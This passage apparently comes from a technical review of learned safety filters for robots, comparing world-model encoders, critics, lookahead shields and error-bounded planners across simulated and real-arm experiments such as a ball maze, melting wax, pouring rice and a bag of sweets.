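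More accurate predictions did not always improve decisions. After training on 50 trajectories of random actions, the model's videos of the unseen tasks were much more accurate, but the planner's performance fell from 0.28 to 0.23. The difference is uncertain because each score averages only three episodes per task. Wang found a similar gap with more episodes. Increasing one world model's training data from 25 to 400 episodes reduced its prediction error by a factor of 3.4, but collisions only fell from 16% to 14%.

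Collecting such data on a real robot is also risky, because a search for unfamiliar outcomes may cause the failures that the safety filter should prevent. Seo and colleagues proposed using disagreement to guide safe exploration but did not test the idea.

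## Tests of what image representations keep about safety

Better training data can correct a world model's predictions, but no critic or transition function can use information the encoder has discarded. If the encoder maps two scenes to the same latent state, either kind of filter must treat them alike. When an action is dangerous in only one of the scenes, the filter will misjudge it in one of them.

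### Images against the true state

Images sometimes contain everything a filter needs. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy tested this on their simulated Dubins car with its round obstacle. They trained one critic on a world model's latent state and another on the car's true position and heading, then compared both with the exact solution.

The comparison used the F1 score, which combines the share of "safe" verdicts that were correct with the share of safe states that the filter recognised. A perfect filter scores 1. The image-based filter scored 0.984 and the filter with the true state scored 0.987. The image-based filter was more cautious, wrongly marking 0.3% of all states as safe, compared with 1.1% for the other filter. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy also started the car in 250 states from which the exact controller could avoid a collision. The image-based fallback policy avoided a collision from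 240 of them, and the policy with the true state did so from 246.

The task suits images unusually well because nothing that affects safety was hidden from the filter. The picture showed the car and the obstacle from above, the filter received the heading as a separate number, and the speed never changed.

### A block that the encoder leaves out

Mootz and colleagues studied a harder case, in which the danger is visible but the encoder's representation may omit it. In their simulation, a planner pushes a ball through a U-shaped maze to a goal, with a block placed at random in one of the maze's seven free cells. The encoders receive the current and previous camera images, along with the ball's position and velocity. The block appears only in the images.

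The filter checks one action at a time, which consists of five consecutive pushes. If it refuses, the ball brakes. Mootz and colleagues call an action a hazard if the five pushes, or the braking after them, bring the ball into contact with a wall or the block. Each filter is a classifier that scores the latent state and the action directly, so it works like a critic-only filter with braking as the fallback policy. Mootz and colleagues compared three encoders:

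- **Planner latent.** This is the world model's own latent state of 192 numbers. Its training involved no safety labels.
- **Jointly trained latent.** The same type of world model also learned to predict the safety label during training.
- **Safety latent.** A separate network, placed beside the unchanged world model, learned only to predict whether an action is a hazard and how the braking turns out. It outputs 16 image features, to which the ball's position and velocity are added.

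#### Measuring the overlap

Two recorded scenes almost never have exactly the same latent state, so Mootz and colleagues divided the latent states into 100 clusters of similar states and the actions into 9 bins. They called each pairing of a cluster with a bin a cell. The overlap is the share of safe transitions that lie in a cell with at least one hazard.

Suppose there are 100 safe transitions in three cells. The first cell holds 40 safe transitions and no hazards, the second holds 50 safe transitions and one hazard, and the third holds 10 safe transitions and 30 hazards. The overlap is 60%. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard must refuse the second and third cells, which hold 60 safe transitions. It can accept the first cell, so it need not refuse more than 60. The same reasoning proves that the overlap equals the smallest share of safe transitions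 that such a filter must refuse.

The example also shows how sensitive the measure is, since a single hazard counted against 50 safe transitions. The overlap also depends on cell size. Increasing the number of clusters from 100 to 200 lowered it from about 0.45 to 0.37 for the safety latent and from about 0.97 to 0.85 for the planner latent. The overlap can therefore rank encoders at the same cell size, but its absolute value means little. It also doesn't directly limit a trained classifier, which can make different decisions within a cell.

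#### Results

To compare the classifiers fairly, Mootz and colleagues used conformal calibration to set each threshold so that the filter would accept at most 2% of hazards. They also built 600 pairs of scenes. Both scenes in a pair have the same ball, goal and action, but the block is in a different place, so the action is a hazard in one and safe in the other. A filter separates a pair if it classifies both scenes correctly.

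| Encoder | Overlap | Scene pairs separated | Hazards due to the block accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner latent | 0.96–0.97 | 0% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| Jointly trained latent | 0.94–0.96 | 10% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Safety latent | 0.44–0.46 | 86% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

The planner latent did not retain information about the block. The typical distance between the latent states of a pair was about a hundred-thousandth of the distance between unrelated scenes. The filter using this latent made the same decision for both scenes in all 600 pairs, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116.

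All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards overall, the rate they were calibrated to. But the calibration controls only the average over all hazards. Most hazards in the data involved walls, and the ball's position and velocity help predict those. The planner-latent filter could therefore stay near 2% overall while accepting 15% of the hazards that the block caused.

The last column comes from running the planner with each filter in 109 episodes in which the block did not cut off the goal. Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 48% of all 150 episodes ended in a collision. The safety-latent filter cut collisions to about 7%. The other two cut them further, to 4% and 1%, largely because they stopped the planner in more than 60% of the episodes. The 2% limit does not strictly apply, because Mootz and colleagues calibrated it on random actions, not the planner's.

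The refusal rates depend on both what each encoder keeps and how easily a classifier can learn from it. A classifier given the true state, including the block's position, refused 25.9% of safe actions, compared with 16.1% for the safety latent. The scene pairs are better evidence about missing information, because only the block can explain a difference between the two scenes.

All the results come from one maze and one type of world model, with a single training run each for the planner latent and the jointly trained latent. This world model learned without reconstructing images. Mootz and colleagues did not test DreamerV3, which is trained to reconstruct images from its latent state. That training encourages its encoder to keep information about a visible block.

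#### What this means for lookahead

An encoder trained on safety labels helps a filter that scores actions directly, but it comes without the transition function that a lookahead filter needs. The lookahead filter cannot use the world model's predictions instead, because these are planner latents. The ball hits the block in one scene of a pair and rolls past it in the other, but the world model's transition function receives practically the same input for both scenes and returns the same prediction, so no later network can recover the block from it.

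A designer could train a new transition function on the safety latent, but Mootz and colleagues did not try this. The function would have to predict the next safety latent from 20 numbers chosen for a different purpose. Adding the safety labels to the world model would give both filters a shared latent state, but it hardly helped in this experiment. A heavier weight on the safety labels might have worked better. In the earlier simulation comparison, fine-tuning the encoder for safety also reduced violations and left the old transition function unusable.

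### Constraints the camera cannot show

A new encoder can recover only what the images contain. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) reports two experiments with a real robot arm in which the camera did not capture something important.

#### Melting wax

In the first experiment, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax below 72°C. A colour camera shows melted wax but not temperature, while an infrared camera shows temperature. The nominal policy left the pan on the hotplate, so the filter had to detect the danger and lift the pan. The team trained Dreamer-type world models on 180 recorded lifts, then trained critics on trajectories generated by those models. The finished filters scored the proposed action directly.

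The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials with both cameras, but failed to lift it in 17 of 20 with the colour camera alone. The colour-only filter's fallback policy had never learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating. When the team simulated a lift in the colour-only world model, the model wrongly predicted that the wax would overheat.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy also measured how much of the uncertainty about the safety label each camera's image removes. The infrared image removed about 80% and the colour image about 22%. A simple classifier on the colour images was still right 87% of the time, mainly because most images were safe. Its accuracy was only 63% when safe and unsafe images were weighted equally, so a designer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed how little the colour images reveal about safety.

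The team then trained a third world model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared images too. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials with no infrared camera on the robot, so the extra training had taught the fallback policy what to do. But the colour images still contained no more information about the temperature, so the filter could not determine when to intervene. It intervened at widely varying temperatures, on average much earlier than the filter with both cameras.

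In a simulated version, a vehicle stands on a hot region and must leave before it overheats, but the colour image shows the burn only after the vehicle has left. The fallback policy trained on colour images stopped the vehicle inside the hot region. In the policy's world model, staying there was safe because no burn ever appeared.

#### Pouring rice

In the second experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera can show a spill, but it can't show beforehand whether the bottle contains rice. This filter looked ahead by predicting the outcome of the nominal policy's next 16 actions, and it refused them if a classifier gave any predicted state too high a probability of failure.

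The camera-only model put the probability of a spill below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that led to one. With a touch sensor in the gripper, the model made this mistake only once. The team then used 50 recorded spills to calibrate both filters to miss about 12% of spills. The camera-only filter needed a threshold of 2%, and the filter with touch needed 24%.

After calibration, each filter let the arm spill rice in 7 of 50 trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, the filter with touch allowed the pouring motion in 30 of 50 trials, and the camera-only filter allowed it in 9. As in the maze, the filter with less information had to block many more harmless actions to be equally safe.

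The wax filter used only the critic and the rice filter used predictions, but both failed when the camera was the only sensor. Swapping their decision rules would not have supplied the missing temperature or the weight of the rice.

### When a lossy encoder still allows a guarantee

Missing information may only require a safety filter to be more cautious, or it may make any guarantee impossible. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) shows that this depends on how the hidden quantity behaves over time.

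Suppose a system has two variables, and the encoder keeps only the first. The second doubles every second, never affects the first, and lowers the true safety value h by half of the second variable's value. If both variables start at zero, h stays at 1 forever. If the second starts at 0.01 instead, h falls below zero after about 7.6 seconds. The latent state is zero throughout both runs, and the world model predicts it with zero error. No monitor that uses only latent states and actions can distinguish the runs, and no function of the latent state can be a valid safety certificate.

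This requires the hidden quantity to be invisible, to grow without being corrected, and to lower safety without limit. If the quantity fades on its own, it stays within a known range. If its effect on safety levels off, the designer can assume the worst case. The rice bottle is an example of the second case, since at worst it is full, and the camera-only filter behaved much as if every bottle might be full.

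When the loss is limited, the true safety always stays above

−(L d / r + D)

Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the latent barrier function, d is the model error, and r is the rate at which the barrier condition lets the system approach the boundary. The first term is Lutkus and colleagues' margin for model error. The second term, D, is the fiber defect. The designer picks one reference state for each latent state, and D is the most that any other reachable state with the same latent state can fall below the reference state in safety. The barrier function must not rate any latent state as safer than its reference state. To guarantee safety using this lower limit, the designer has to leave room for both terms.

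Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian illustrate the worst case with a cart that must balance a pole while staying within 2 metres of the centre of its track. An encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and its rate of change keeps enough information to balance the pole. In two simulated runs with identical latent histories, the cart left opposite ends of the track, after 1.8 seconds in one and 9.0 seconds in the other.

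They then trained 60 small encoders that compress the cart's and pole's four state variables into two numbers. Half were also trained to keep the cart's position recoverable from those two numbers.

| | Without position goal | With position goal |
|---|---|---|
| Average model error | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Median estimated fiber defect | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Encoders for which the bound leaves a usable safe region | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

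The table leaves out one encoder whose controller drove the cart off the track. The encoders with the position goal had slightly larger model errors on average, so a designer who chose the encoder with the most accurate predictions could easily have picked one that hides the danger. True safety is at most 1 here, so a defect of 0.80 is 80% of that upper bound.

Because 59 of the 60 controllers kept the cart on the track, the experiment measures what the theory can guarantee, not how safely the carts behaved. The count of 29 depends on the chosen rate, r = 4, and falls to 3 of 30 at r = 1. The encoders received the true state instead of images, and the defects are estimates from samples. Computing the defect also requires the true state, so the maze study counts labelled transitions instead.

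### Speed, stacked frames and memory

A single image does not show speed, which is why DreamerV3 keeps a memory and DINO-WM uses several frames. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a short proof of this limit in *Frozen in a Frame*. Without motion blur, an image depends only on the positions of objects, so anything an encoder computes from it also depends only on those positions, however large the network is.

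One study tested LeWM, a world model that learns to predict the next image's latent state. A linear probe on the latent state of a single image explained about 95% of the variation in position but could not recover speed in any of four benchmark tasks. The study also started pairs of simulations from the same image with opposite velocities. In one task, the simulated scenes were more than 230 pixels apart after six seconds, but the model's predictions differed by less than 1% of that distance.

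Tabbara and colleagues use this limit to answer the question of whether a critic-only filter needs a world model. In their simulations, the speed was either constant or supplied by sensor readings. Without such readings, a designer can give the critic several recent frames or use a recurrent model. With a recurrent model, the critic cannot run without the world model, which updates the memory.

This is a good reason to keep the part of the world model that updates its memory from the images already seen, but not to predict the outcome of each action. The critic can score the action from that memory. The safety latent in the maze needed no world model, since its encoder compared two consecutive frames and also received the ball's velocity.

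Lookahead does not solve the problem either if the critic receives only one frame. A DINO-WM transition function receives three frames, so it can infer the car's speed and correctly predict that the car will be 2 metres closer to the wall. But if the critic receives only the features of that predicted frame, it lacks the speed it needs to determine whether the car can stop. The designer has to pass the critic a short history that includes the predicted frame.

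A history contains information about speed, but the network may not use it. Zhang and colleagues could not recover speeds with a linear probe, even from three consecutive LeWM latent states, possibly because small errors in each position are larger than the distance moved between frames. To address this, they compute the differences between consecutive position codes and have the model predict these too. In a task that required stopping at a goal, this reduced the final distance to the goal by 55% for a pendulum and 64% for a cart with a pole, compared with a model without the differences.

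Recurrent models also lose some speed information. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, trained DreamerV3 and two other world models on three simple control tasks, then trained small networks to read positions and speeds from the latent states. Position errors were mostly between 0 and 7% of the error from a network trained on shuffled labels, and speed errors between 3 and 22%. Models trained on images had much larger speed errors than models given the true state.

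The errors were largest at high speeds, where they are most dangerous. If the car that brakes at 8 m/s² is travelling at 80 km/h but the latent state indicates 72 km/h, the filter would predict a stopping distance of 25 metres, when the car needs 31.

In the same experiments, DreamerV3 earned high rewards even though its predictions became inaccurate after only a few steps. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the policy and value networks may compensate for faults in the transition function. If safety critics can do the same, this would favour scoring actions directly, but the study did not include one.

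Memory adds the risk of keeping information after the world has changed. For example, a filter's memory might still show a lane as empty after a car hidden behind a truck has moved into it. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, warns of both this fault and its opposite, "state aliasing", in which different physical states are merged into one latent state. The survey recommends testing whether the model's uncertainty grows while an object is out of view, and finds little direct research on outdated memory in safety applications. The guarantees for lossy encoders do not yet cover recurrent models.

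### A constraint given as an image

The filters described so far each learned one fixed failure set. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose the failure at run time with an image, such as one showing sweets in a part of the table that should stay clear. The latent state must therefore support comparing any two scenes as well as predicting danger.

The margin function measures how much the current latent state differs from the constraint image's. Agrawal and colleagues first pass both states through a projector, a small network trained to give similar outputs for scenes with similar positions. Conformal calibration then sets how similar a scene must be to count as a failure. During training in imagination, they use randomly chosen recorded images as constraints, so the critic learns to handle many different constraints. The finished filter predicts one step ahead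 and compares the safety value with the calibrated threshold.

On the Dubins car, the team tested 50 constraint images against the exact solution. They also measured how often the fallback policy avoided the failure set from 250 safe starting states.

| Version | Unsafe states marked as safe | Starts kept safe |
|---|---|---|
| True state instead of images | 5.0% | 98.8% |
| AnySafe | 8.2% | 92.4% |
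| AnySafe without the projector | 48.0% | 83.6% |
| AnySafe, with the critic also limited to projected states | 11.3% | 50.4% |

Without the projector, the similarity scores predicted danger poorly, because two latent states can differ in ways unrelated to the constraint. But the projector learned to compare positions, so it dropped the car's heading, which the critic needs. The margin function doesn't need the heading, because it only determines whether the car is in the failure set now. A critic given only projected states cannot distinguish a car driving towards the obstacle from one driving away, and its fallback policy failed from half of the starting states. AnySafe therefore uses the projected states for the margin function and gives the critic the full latent state.

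The same distinction explains why the safety latent in the maze could be so small. Its labels described the outcome of taking an action and then braking, so its encoder had to keep whatever affects that outcome. An encoder trained only to recognise present failures would not need to keep heading or speed.

Agrawal and colleagues also tested AnySafe, with a DINO-WM world model, on a real arm that sweeps small objects across a table. They replayed 30 sweeps towards regions marked by constraint images, and fewer than 2% of the recorded states came closer to the marked region than the threshold allowed. When the constraint lay between two regions that the team had trained fixed filters for, AnySafe recognised it and none of the fixed filters did. Similarity between raw DINOv2 features again gave poor safety values. AnySafe needs position labels to train the projector, and it handles only constraints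 like those in the world model's training images.

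## Trials of complete filters and of longer lookahead

A complete trial runs the encoder, world model, critic, fallback policy and threshold together on a task. It can show that a filter prevents failures and runs fast enough for a robot. To find out whether a particular part produced the result, researchers need a second run that changes only that part, and few published trials include one.

### Lifting a block from between two others

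Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy tested their one-step lookahead filter on a simulated arm that had to lift a green block from between two red ones close beside it. The arm could push and tilt the red blocks, but a run counted as a failure if either fell. The filter received images from two cameras, the joint angles and the gripper position. The nominal policy, trained using DreamerV3 with a reward for lifting the green block and a penalty for toppling the red ones, still toppled a red block in 36% of runs.

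The team compared their filter with one that used a SQRL critic. Each version ran from 50 random starting positions.

| Filter | Lifted safely | Red block fell | Not finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL critic, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL critic, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Worst-moment critic, threshold 0.4 | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Falls dropped from 18 (36%) to 10 (20%). Two equally safe systems would differ by at least that much about one time in ten, so this is moderate evidence that the filter made the arm safer. The two SQRL filters had 14 and 11 falls, too close to 10 to tell whether they differed in safety from the worst-moment critic.

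The differences in unfinished runs are much larger. Halving the SQRL threshold prevented three falls but left 33 more runs unfinished, probably because the critic gave many harmless states a risk between 0.05 and 0.1. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy conclude that their own filter is less sensitive to its settings, but they report it at only one threshold, so the table shows that SQRL is sensitive without showing whether their filter is less so.

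Both filters scored the predicted next state, and their critics shared a world model and a failure classifier. The experiment therefore compares two training objectives under the same decision rule. It does not test whether either critic would have worked as well without the prediction.

In one recorded sequence of 28 steps, the failure classifier detected a failure only at the last step, when the red blocks had fallen, but the critic's safety value was already negative at step 14, as the blocks began to tip. A filter that applied only the classifier to a one-step prediction would have reacted at step 27, far too late to prevent the fall. It would have needed to predict about 15 steps ahead to reject the action that made the fall unavoidable.

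### An open bag of sweets on a real arm

The same paper describes trials on a Franka arm with an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings, of which 1,000 showed random motion, 150 showed lifts that spilled nothing and 150 showed lifts that spilled. To label the failures, one of the researchers marked the frame where the spill began in each recording, which took about two and a half hours.

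In the first trial, a person moved the arm freely with a handheld controller. Without the filter, the person could grab the bag by its closed end, pull up sharply and spill the sweets. With the filter, the fallback policy took over during the pull and the sweets stayed in the bag. When the person held the closed end and moved the bag from side to side, the filter slowed the motion but allowed it. It did not intervene when the person lifted the bag by its open end. The paper gives these results as examples, without counts, so they show that the filter can distinguish such motions but not how reliably.

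In the next trials, two policies trained on 100 demonstrations each replaced the person. The weak policy learned from lifts by the closed end, which the team had made harmless by sealing the opening inside the bag. The strong policy learned from careful lifts by the middle. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy recorded 15 runs for each policy with and without the filter.

| Nominal policy | Runs with a spill, no filter | Runs with a spill, with filter |
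|---|---|---|
| Weak | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Strong | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

If the weak policy were equally safe with and without the filter, results this different would occur only about 3% of the time. Spills were also smaller with the filter. The unfiltered weak policy often lost about 85% of the bag, while three of the four filtered spills were a single sweet and the fourth was 24% of the bag. The strong policy spilled one sweet with the filter and one without.

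The team counted only runs in which the arm grasped the bag, so the table would omit any run in which a filter stopped the arm before the grasp. For the weak policy, the paper also reports spills but not how often the arm finished the lift. This matters because a similar switching filter in the later trials of LatentCBF prevented every spill but stalled in 62% of runs.

These trials show that the encoder, prediction, critic and fallback policy work together on a real arm at 15 Hz. No run used the critic alone, so the trials do not show whether the prediction contributed anything. Cao and Bansal came closer to testing this in their trials with a tomato in a dustpan, where they ran both the plain lookahead filter and the critic-only ACoFi, but the two filters also set their thresholds differently.

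#### New bags and a new tablecloth

The last trials tested the filter in conditions missing from its training data. The team replayed one recorded lift known to spill. The filter prevented the spill with green and purple Skittles bags, and also with a black cloth over the table. It failed with Classic and Peanut M&M's, which have stiffer bags and contents that weigh different amounts. With the Classic bag, the filter began to intervene before the spill but could not stop it.

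Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy suggest that the DINOv2 encoder recognises all these objects as bags of sweets, while the transition function has learned only how a Skittles bag moves. If so, a critic-only filter trained in the same world model would have failed too. A filter needs only a good encoder to handle a new colour, but it needs new recordings to learn how a new material moves. The paper shows only one replay per condition, however, so the evidence is thin.

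### A world model that chooses the replacement action

The block task above is adapted from one that Thananjeyan and colleagues built for Recovery RL in 2020. Recovery RL is a critic-only filter with a separate recovery policy, which has two versions. In the model-free version, a network outputs the action with the lowest risk score. In the model-based version, a planner uses a learned dynamics model to predict the results of candidate actions and the critic to choose among them. For tasks with camera images, the planner works on a learned latent state.

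Thananjeyan and colleagues compared the model-free and model-based versions of their method with five other methods for safe learning on six simulated tasks, with ten training runs each. They scored each method by dividing the number of task successes during training by the number of violations, after adding one to each. In the four navigation tasks, one of which used images, both versions scored far higher than the alternatives. In the two tasks that required pulling a block out from among others, the model-based version again did best, while the model-free version did much worse. They suggest that planning compensates for errors in the critic.

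The two versions share the critic-only trigger, so the gap between them comes from the recovery policy. A designer can therefore benefit from a world model without using it to judge the nominal action. Planning only after a refusal also adds no computing time to the steps where the filter accepts the nominal action.

The paper also reports that, in most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. Either the trigger came too late for any policy to recover, or the recovery policy chose bad actions. The gain from planning in the block tasks suggests that the recovery policy chose bad actions at least some of the time, which a better decision rule would not fix.

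The comparison with the other five methods is less informative about filters, because Recovery RL changed more than the decision rule. It trained the critic and recovery policy on recorded violations before the robot started learning the task, and removing this pretraining made the results much worse. (The other methods that used a critic received the same recordings.) Recovery RL also relabelled the task policy's training data. When the filter replaced an action, the data paired the outcome with the action the task policy had proposed, so that the policy could learn what its proposals led to. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed the task.

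The ratio doesn't show how many violations a method had. A method with 89 successes and 9 violations scores 9, and so does one with 899 successes and 99 violations, although the second had eleven times as many violations.

The Recovery RL paper also reports a trial on a real surgical robot, the da Vinci Research Kit. The robot had to move its instrument tip to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching printed obstacles, using images from an overhead camera. Over three training runs per method, Recovery RL's ratio of task successes to constraint violations was about three times that of the next best method. This shows that a filter with a critic-only trigger can work from camera images on hardware, though the obstacles were fixed and the motion was much simpler than that of a bag of sweets.

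### Simulating the nominal policy for several steps

The latent shield of He and colleagues was the first of these filters to predict several steps in latent space. In their first task, an agent sees a grid as an image and has to reach targets without entering red squares. The shield predicted 20 possible futures of two steps each. In the second task, a car drives towards the edge of a cliff and earns more reward the closer it gets. Its controls sometimes stick, which makes it repeat its previous action. The shield predicted 10 possible futures of six steps each in this task.

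He and colleagues compared the shield with an unshielded Dreamer agent and with a shield that looks ahead by running the environment's own program. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Task | Violations per test episode: no shield | Latent shield | True simulator | Violations in training: no shield | Latent shield | True simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed layout | 2.25 | 0.30 | 0 | 2,306 | 1,262 | 0 |
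| Grid, varying layouts | 33.7 | 4.50 | 0 | 15,309 | 14,018 | 0 |
| Cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 58 | 24 |
| Cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 158 | 92 | 80 |

In the grid, the latent shield cut test-time violations to about a seventh, and a shield using the true simulator eliminated them. The latent shield's remaining violations must come from its learned model, its failure labels or its sampling, because the simulator-based shield has exact dynamics and searches all the options. But the grid is an easy test of lookahead because the agent can always stay where it is. It can therefore avoid a red square right up to the step that would enter it, so predicting one step ahead would be enough.

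The cliff requires foresight because a fast car cannot stop immediately, but the shields had few violations to prevent there. When controls stuck half the time, violations per episode averaged 0.18 (standard deviation 0.84) with the latent shield and 0.22 (1.18) with the true simulator, so the two are indistinguishable.

Any learned shield allows some violations during training because it needs examples of them before it can predict them. He and colleagues also kept their shield off at first so that a bad early model would not block exploration. With varying grid layouts, the shield prevented only about 8% of the violations during training, a reduction much smaller than the variation between runs.

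During training, He and colleagues also replaced the task policy's normal reward with a punishment whenever a violation occurred or the shield intervened, and they added the violation labels to the world model's training objective. Some of the drop in violations may therefore come from a safer task policy or a better latent state. The paper reports no test of the trained policy without the shield.

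#### Adding critics beyond the horizon

In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) made several changes at once. They dropped the punishment and the gradual introduction of the shield, and replaced the safe-or-unsafe labels with predicted costs. They trained a separate policy to minimise those costs instead of trying other actions until one passed. They also added the safety critics that estimate what happens after the last predicted step.

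Goodall and Belardinelli tested their later 2023 version on five Atari games. They compared it with DreamerV3 without a shield and DreamerV3 with a Lagrangian penalty, which lowers the reward when violations occur by an amount that adapts during training. The table gives the total violations over ten million training steps.

| Game | No shield | Lagrangian penalty | Shield | Reduction from no shield |
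|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 33% |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 92% |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 21% |
| Kung Fu Master | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 97% |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 45% |

The shielded agent's best score matched or beat the unshielded agent's in every game except Enduro, where it was lower by 2 points out of 2,369. In Seaquest, the best score was 145,550 with the shield and 4,860 without it. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute these results to the games, in which avoiding violations also helps the player score. That would not hold for a robot that must hurry past an obstacle.

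Each number comes from a single training run, so the large reductions in Double Dunk and Kung Fu Master are probably real, but the smaller ones could partly reflect chance. In Enduro, two older game-playing methods with neither a world model nor a shield had fewer violations (129,012 and 108,000) than the shielded agent, so the choice of base algorithm mattered more there than the shield. The paper includes no version without the critics and none that uses a critic without the rollout, so the results support the complete method but can't show how much each part contributes.

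In 2024 Goodall and Belardinelli moved to Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks in which the shortest route to the goal often crosses a hazard. The plain shield gave very uneven returns. They suggest that the task policy kept steering into the hazard and the shield kept braking, so the agent made no progress. The switching filters on the robot arm stalled in a similar way.

The remedy was to subtract the predicted cost of violations from the task policy's reward during training. Averaged over five training runs, the simplest version cut total violations by 43% to 63% on three tasks compared with the Lagrangian penalty. On the easiest task, violations fell from 24,996 to 9,354, but returns also fell from 19.2 to 17.3. On the hardest, returns fell from 15.8 to 10.6. In a run ten times as long, the simplest version became unstable, while two more elaborate penalties did not. A filter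 that needs its task policy retrained in this way can no longer be attached unchanged to an arbitrary controller.

### Planning ten steps with bounds on the model error

The theory of model errors suggests that predicting more steps should make a filter worse unless something limits how the errors grow. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, present a method that limits this growth. It is a planner and not a filter, since it produces the robot's actions itself and does not check those of another controller. At each step, it does the following:

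1. An encoder compresses the camera image into a few numbers (between 5 and 12 in the tasks with safety constraints) and adds their change since the previous image, which represents speed.
2. The planner searches for a sequence of 5 or 10 actions that approaches the goal, using the learned transition function.
3. Along with the actions, it computes a feedback rule that states how to adjust each later action if the robot has strayed from the plan.
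4. It calculates a tube around the planned path, the region the real latent states could reach given the known size of the model's errors. The whole tube has to stay out of the failure set and within the region that the calibration data cover.
5. The robot carries out the first action, and the planner starts again from the new image.

The feedback rule makes a longer horizon usable. If each step adds a model error of up to 0.02 and the system enlarges existing errors by 20% per step, the error can reach 0.52 after ten steps without feedback. If feedback instead halves the existing error at each step, the error never exceeds 0.04.

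Conformal calibration on recorded transitions sets the size of the one-step error. The planner allows a 1% chance of leaving the tube at each step, to keep the total chance over ten steps at 10%. A second calibration sets the threshold of the failure classifier.

#### Results in simulation

Nath and colleagues tested the planner on three simulated tasks. A two-jointed arm had to reach a pose without folding its second joint into a forbidden range. Another arm had to move a cube while keeping its gripper below 9 centimetres, and a pair of arms had to carry a rope past a bump on the tabletop. The table gives the share of about 35 runs that had no violation and, in parentheses, the share that also reached the goal.

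| Method | Two-jointed arm | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full planner | 100% (100%) | 94% (94%) | 100% (89%) |
| Planner without the error tube | 100% (97%) | 31% (28%) | 69% (61%) |
| One-step lookahead filter | 100% (100%) | 0% (0%) | 37% (37%) |
| No safety constraint | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 54% (54%) |

The first two rows give the cleanest comparison in these trials because they use the same world model, classifier, horizon and optimiser. The filter that predicted ten steps without allowing for model error broke the height limit in most of the cube runs. Adding the tube almost eliminated those violations and increased computing time only slightly, from 0.60 to 0.65 seconds per step on the rope task and from about 0.35 to 0.36 on the cube.

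The row for the one-step filter is weak evidence for planning further ahead. Nath and colleagues built their own version of the filter of Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy on their own compact latent state, and they report that its safety value failed to separate safe from unsafe states in the rope task. The filtered rope runs were safe less often than the unfiltered ones. Nath and colleagues also generally used a threshold of zero, which leaves no allowance for errors in the critic. The full planner has no critic, so the comparison shows that this critic was poor but gives little evidence about how many steps a filter with a good critic should predict.

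In a separate ablation on the two-jointed arm without a safety constraint, the planner reached the goal in 83.5% of runs when the transition function had learned to predict five steps in a row from its own outputs, and in 24.5% when it had learned to predict only one. A designer who wants to look far ahead should evidently train the model on multi-step predictions, which DINO-WM's standard training does not include.

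#### What the guarantee covers

Nath and colleagues prove that the real latent states stay inside the tube for the whole plan with at least the chosen probability. This guarantee covers a single plan, not a whole episode with dozens of new plans. For the rope, the calibration allowed a 40% chance of error, so the theoretical guarantee is much weaker than the 100% in the table.

The theorem also assumes that the model's errors during planning resemble those in the calibration data, which came from expert recordings. A plan that swerves around an obstacle may take the robot where the experts never went. Keeping the tube near the recorded latent states reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. As with every latent filter, the guarantee doesn't cover hazards that the encoder leaves out of the latent state.

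The planner is still too slow for most robots. On an Nvidia RTX 4090, it took about 0.36 seconds per step for the cube and 0.65 seconds for the rope, or 2.8 and 1.5 decisions per second. The recordings for both tasks ran at 20 Hz, so the planner would have to become 7 to 13 times as fast to match that rate. Nath and colleagues used the planner to move a rope with a real pair of robot arms, but they left out the safety constraints and the tube.

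In the rice-pouring trials, a filter that predicted 16 steps ran on real hardware, but those trials compared sensors and kept the horizon fixed. None of the trials described here varied the horizon while keeping the model, critic and fallback policy the same, so they do not establish the best number of steps to predict. They do show that several kinds of filter can prevent failures, and that one-step lookahead can do so on a real arm at 15 Hz.
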